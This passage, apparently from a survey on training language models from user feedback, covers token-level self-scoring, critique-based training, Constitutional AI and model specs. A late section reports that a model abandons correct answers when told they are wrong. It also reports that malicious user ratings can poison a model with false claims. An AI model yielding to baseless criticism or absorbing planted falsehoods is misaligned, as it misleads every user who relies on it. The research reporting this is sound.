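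The update has the same form as in MacGlashan and colleagues' COACH algorithm, but uses A in place of a person's approval. The model calculates A itself, and the method needs neither a reward model nor a second answer.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also connect A to the user's reward function. If users choose their replies by a formula like the one for reward-rational choice, and the model updates on those replies as probability theory prescribes, the average of A over a whole answer equals the user's reward minus a normalising term. They call this theoretical model highly stylised. The normalising term can differ between answers, so a higher average doesn't necessarily mean a higher reward.

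### Gains from real conversations

The main experiment used real people's messages, which is unusual in this literature. It drew on 14,000 ChatGPT conversations, selected for signs of feedback, with about 50,000 replies. The method is designed for on-policy data, but this test was off-policy because the models in training rescored answers written by GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

| Model and conversations | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | ArenaHard-v2, hard prompts | ArenaHard-v2, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
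|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, selected | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, selected | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, random | 49.3 → 50.7 | 83.9 → 84.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 | 13.7 → 14.0 | 62.5 → 62.4 |

AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model chooses a model's answers over those of a standard model, with a correction for length. IFEval uses a program to check whether answers follow instructions, and the hard prompts in ArenaHard are mathematics and coding tasks. The largest gain was 8.2 points, for Qwen3-4B on AlpacaEval, but the model lost 1.2 points on hard prompts. Qwen3-8B lost 0.6 points on hard prompts when it trained on a random sample of conversations, but gained on AlpacaEval and IFEval. Two Olmo models stayed level or gained less than 2 points on every test.

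The answers themselves did not cause the improvement. When Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged answers, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9. An earlier analysis had found that users expressed some dissatisfaction in more than half of these conversations, so the model was often copying answers that people had complained about.

The method also adapted quickly to individual users, though these were simulated by models. One wanted short, casual answers that a beginner could follow. After 50 replies, a judge model preferred the trained Qwen3-4B to the original more than 85% of the time, and after 200 replies, more than 95%. When the user switched to the opposite preferences after 250 replies, the trained model soon adapted. A single Qwen model played both user and judge, so the 95% measures how well the trained model satisfied that model's idea of a casual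 answer.

### Criticism that is available only in training

A model that revises well after criticism may still write a poor first draft. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts, with a critique in between, mostly improved the second attempt. Because users want a good first attempt, they added two ways of training the model to apply what it learns from critiques to that attempt.

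One way to use a written critique is to train the model on its revised answer. The model answers, reads a critique and tries again, and training then makes the second answer more probable in response to the original request alone. Each revised answer is weighted by its reward minus the average reward of the first attempts. Subtracting the average of the second attempts is more usual but would often leave nothing to learn. If two of eight first attempts are right and all eight revisions are right, each revision would get a weight of 1 − 1 = 0 with the second-attempt average, but gets 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 with the first-attempt average. Because the model wrote the revisions itself, they are also closer to on-policy data than an outside demonstration would be.

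The other way is to train the model to predict the critique, by adding a penalty of −log p(critique | request, answer) to the usual training. This doesn't teach the model to write a better answer, but it lets the model learn from failed attempts. If only one attempt in a thousand succeeds, the model needs about a thousand attempts to learn anything from the reward, while every failed attempt comes with a critique that describes a mistake. The model can also criticise its own drafts later, although in tests with up to five rounds of self-criticism, the improvement levelled off after a few rounds.

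An 8-billion-parameter Llama model was the learner. The scores are for first attempts, without any criticism.

| Test | Before training | Reward only | Two attempts, ordinary training | Learning the revision | Predicting the critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzle) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix (puzzle) | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
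| Shortest Path (puzzle) | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5% | 4.2% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| LitBench (stories, out of 10) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

The gains were very large on puzzles, where the test resembled the training problems, and smaller in mathematics. (For the two mathematics tests, these are the results after training on the DeepMath problems.)

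Song and colleagues then replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct. Learning from revisions worked clearly worse on both Knights and Knaves and MATH500. This is one of the few experiments to change the signal while keeping the algorithm and the source of the behaviour the same, and its result favours a signal that advises as well as evaluates. However, the critic was a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model, almost 30 times the size of the learner. Its detailed critiques could pass on knowledge that the smaller model lacked, so the benefit may come as much from the critic's expertise as from the detail of its feedback.

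### A critique that follows the learner's steps

Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, tested whether a full correct solution is the most useful text to show a learner before it rescores its own answer. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems. One version learned from a yes/no reward for the final answer. The others learned, much as in Kleine Buening and colleagues' method, from the change in each token's probability after the model had read either a reference solution or a step-by-step critique of its own attempt.

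| Signal | Attempts that were right | Problems where the most common answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no reward | 19.7% | 8 of 30 |
| Reference solution | 30.6% | 13 of 30 |
| Step-by-step critique | 35.8% | 17 of 30 |

The critique beat the reward by 16.1 percentage points and the reference solution by 5.3. With 12 attempts at each of 30 test problems, the smaller gap amounts to 19 attempts out of 360. Kara and Ersoy also used the same 30 problems to pick the best point in training for each method and measure, so the lead over the reference solution could easily shrink on new problems. They had chosen problems the learner rarely solved, where a yes/no reward is least informative.

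The proposed explanation for the score is that a reference solution uses its own notation and takes its own route, so after reading it the model assigns lower probabilities to nearly everything in its own attempt, including the correct steps. The critique lowered the probabilities mainly around the mistake. Incidental wording changes in a rewritten email would cause the same problem as the reference solution.

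The wording of the critique mattered a great deal. When it called a step correct without repeating it, the model still lowered its probabilities for that step. When it quoted a wrong step in full before correcting it, the model raised its probabilities for the mistake, probably because language models tend to copy text they have just read. The version that worked copied the correct steps, replaced the first wrong one and finished the solution from there. In the terms used for human feedback, that is closer to a correction with comments than to a critique. A 32-billion-parameter model wrote it using the reference solution, and few users would put that much work into correcting a chatbot's answer.

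### Principles as advice for every answer

Edits and critiques concern one answer at a time, but a person can also write a principle for a model to apply to any number of answers. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2022 with Constitutional AI. In the first stage, a model criticised its own answers to harmful requests according to a written principle and rewrote them, and the researchers used the rewritten answers for SFT. In the second stage, a model judged which of two answers fitted a principle better. The researchers trained a reward model on these judgements and on human comparisons of which answers were more helpful. The same principles therefore guided both the model's corrections and its comparisons.

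Developers now also write rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a model to score answers against. Either way, one sentence from a person can produce thousands of evaluations, but all of them depend on how the judging model interprets that sentence. If the principle is "be considerate to the recipient", a judge may prefer the plumber email with two apologies every time. Ten thousand such comparisons all repeat the same interpretation, so collecting more won't average out the error.

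OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) describes how the company wants its models to weigh different kinds of advice. Models should serve what people value, and instructions are ordinarily the clearest signal of that. An instruction is then evidence about the user's wishes, much as in Jeon and colleagues' theory, and other evidence can add to it. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new part of the Spec explains how earlier conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people intend. If the user asks for two sentences but the plumber also needs the address, the assistant has to judge whether the user would want a third sentence.

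Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do when a case is difficult. Models also have to be trained to follow the principles once they are written down. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) that OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully meet the new Spec and that it is exploring new training methods.

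### Wrong and hostile feedback

All the methods that have a model reread its answer assume the criticism is roughly right. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) tested this assumption by telling a model that its answer to a chemistry question was wrong, whether or not it was. Depending on the stage of training, the model abandoned 22% to 32% of its correct answers and fixed only about 6% of its wrong ones. It treated "wrong" as an instruction to change the answer. The criticism lowered the model's overall accuracy by 3.1 points when tested after the first training stage and by 9.2 points when tested after the last.

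At the last stage, the model lost 32.3% of its right answers and fixed 6.4% of its wrong ones. At those rates, about 83% of complaints would have to be justified for revision to fix as many answers as it spoils. "Wrong" with no explanation is the least informative criticism possible, and a user who names the mistake should get better results. But a method that learns from how the model responds to complaints will also learn from cases where it gives up a right answer.

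Some users mislead a model on purpose. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* gives a real case of someone praising a chatbot for answers that broke its safety rules. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) shows that ordinary users who can only prompt a model and give feedback on its answers can plant false claims in it if it later trains on that feedback. A small number of malicious ratings is enough, and the false claim then reaches everyone who uses the model. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell benign feedback from hostile feedback. They suggest adding principles to the prompt that contains the user's reply, so that the model could discount a reply asking for something it shouldn't do, but they have not tested this.

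Replacing users with a trusted critic model would keep out vandals but also lose information. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) argues that people's feedback contains information that models can't find in the conversation. In the plumber example, only the user knows that the plumber is a friend and that two apologies would seem strange.

### What the learner makes of a complaint

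A user who edits a response marks the words that have to change but gives no reason, while a user who complains gives a reason but leaves the model to find the words. If the model doesn't understand the complaint, it may change nothing or pick the wrong words, and nobody checks its choice. Kleine Buening and colleagues think this explains why smaller and less well-trained models improved less or got worse on some tasks. A user could help by both editing and commenting, which would show the model where the fault was and what kind it was.

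Irrelevant messages seem to do little harm. When a user responded to a drafted email by asking for 27 × 4, the token scores stayed close to zero. But when a user asked for a more formal version of a work email, the model gave much lower scores to words such as "Hey", "Quick" and "Just".

The model has a harder time inferring which other requests a complaint applies to, and an edit usually doesn't make this clear either. Kleine Buening and colleagues' simulated users mostly wanted the same style for every request, so those tests provide little evidence about this problem. Misra and colleagues' users wanted different styles for different kinds of article, and their best summariser sometimes mixed up the styles. For example, it wrote questions and answers for a reader who wanted foreshadowing and emojis, and plain prose for a reader who wanted questions and answers.
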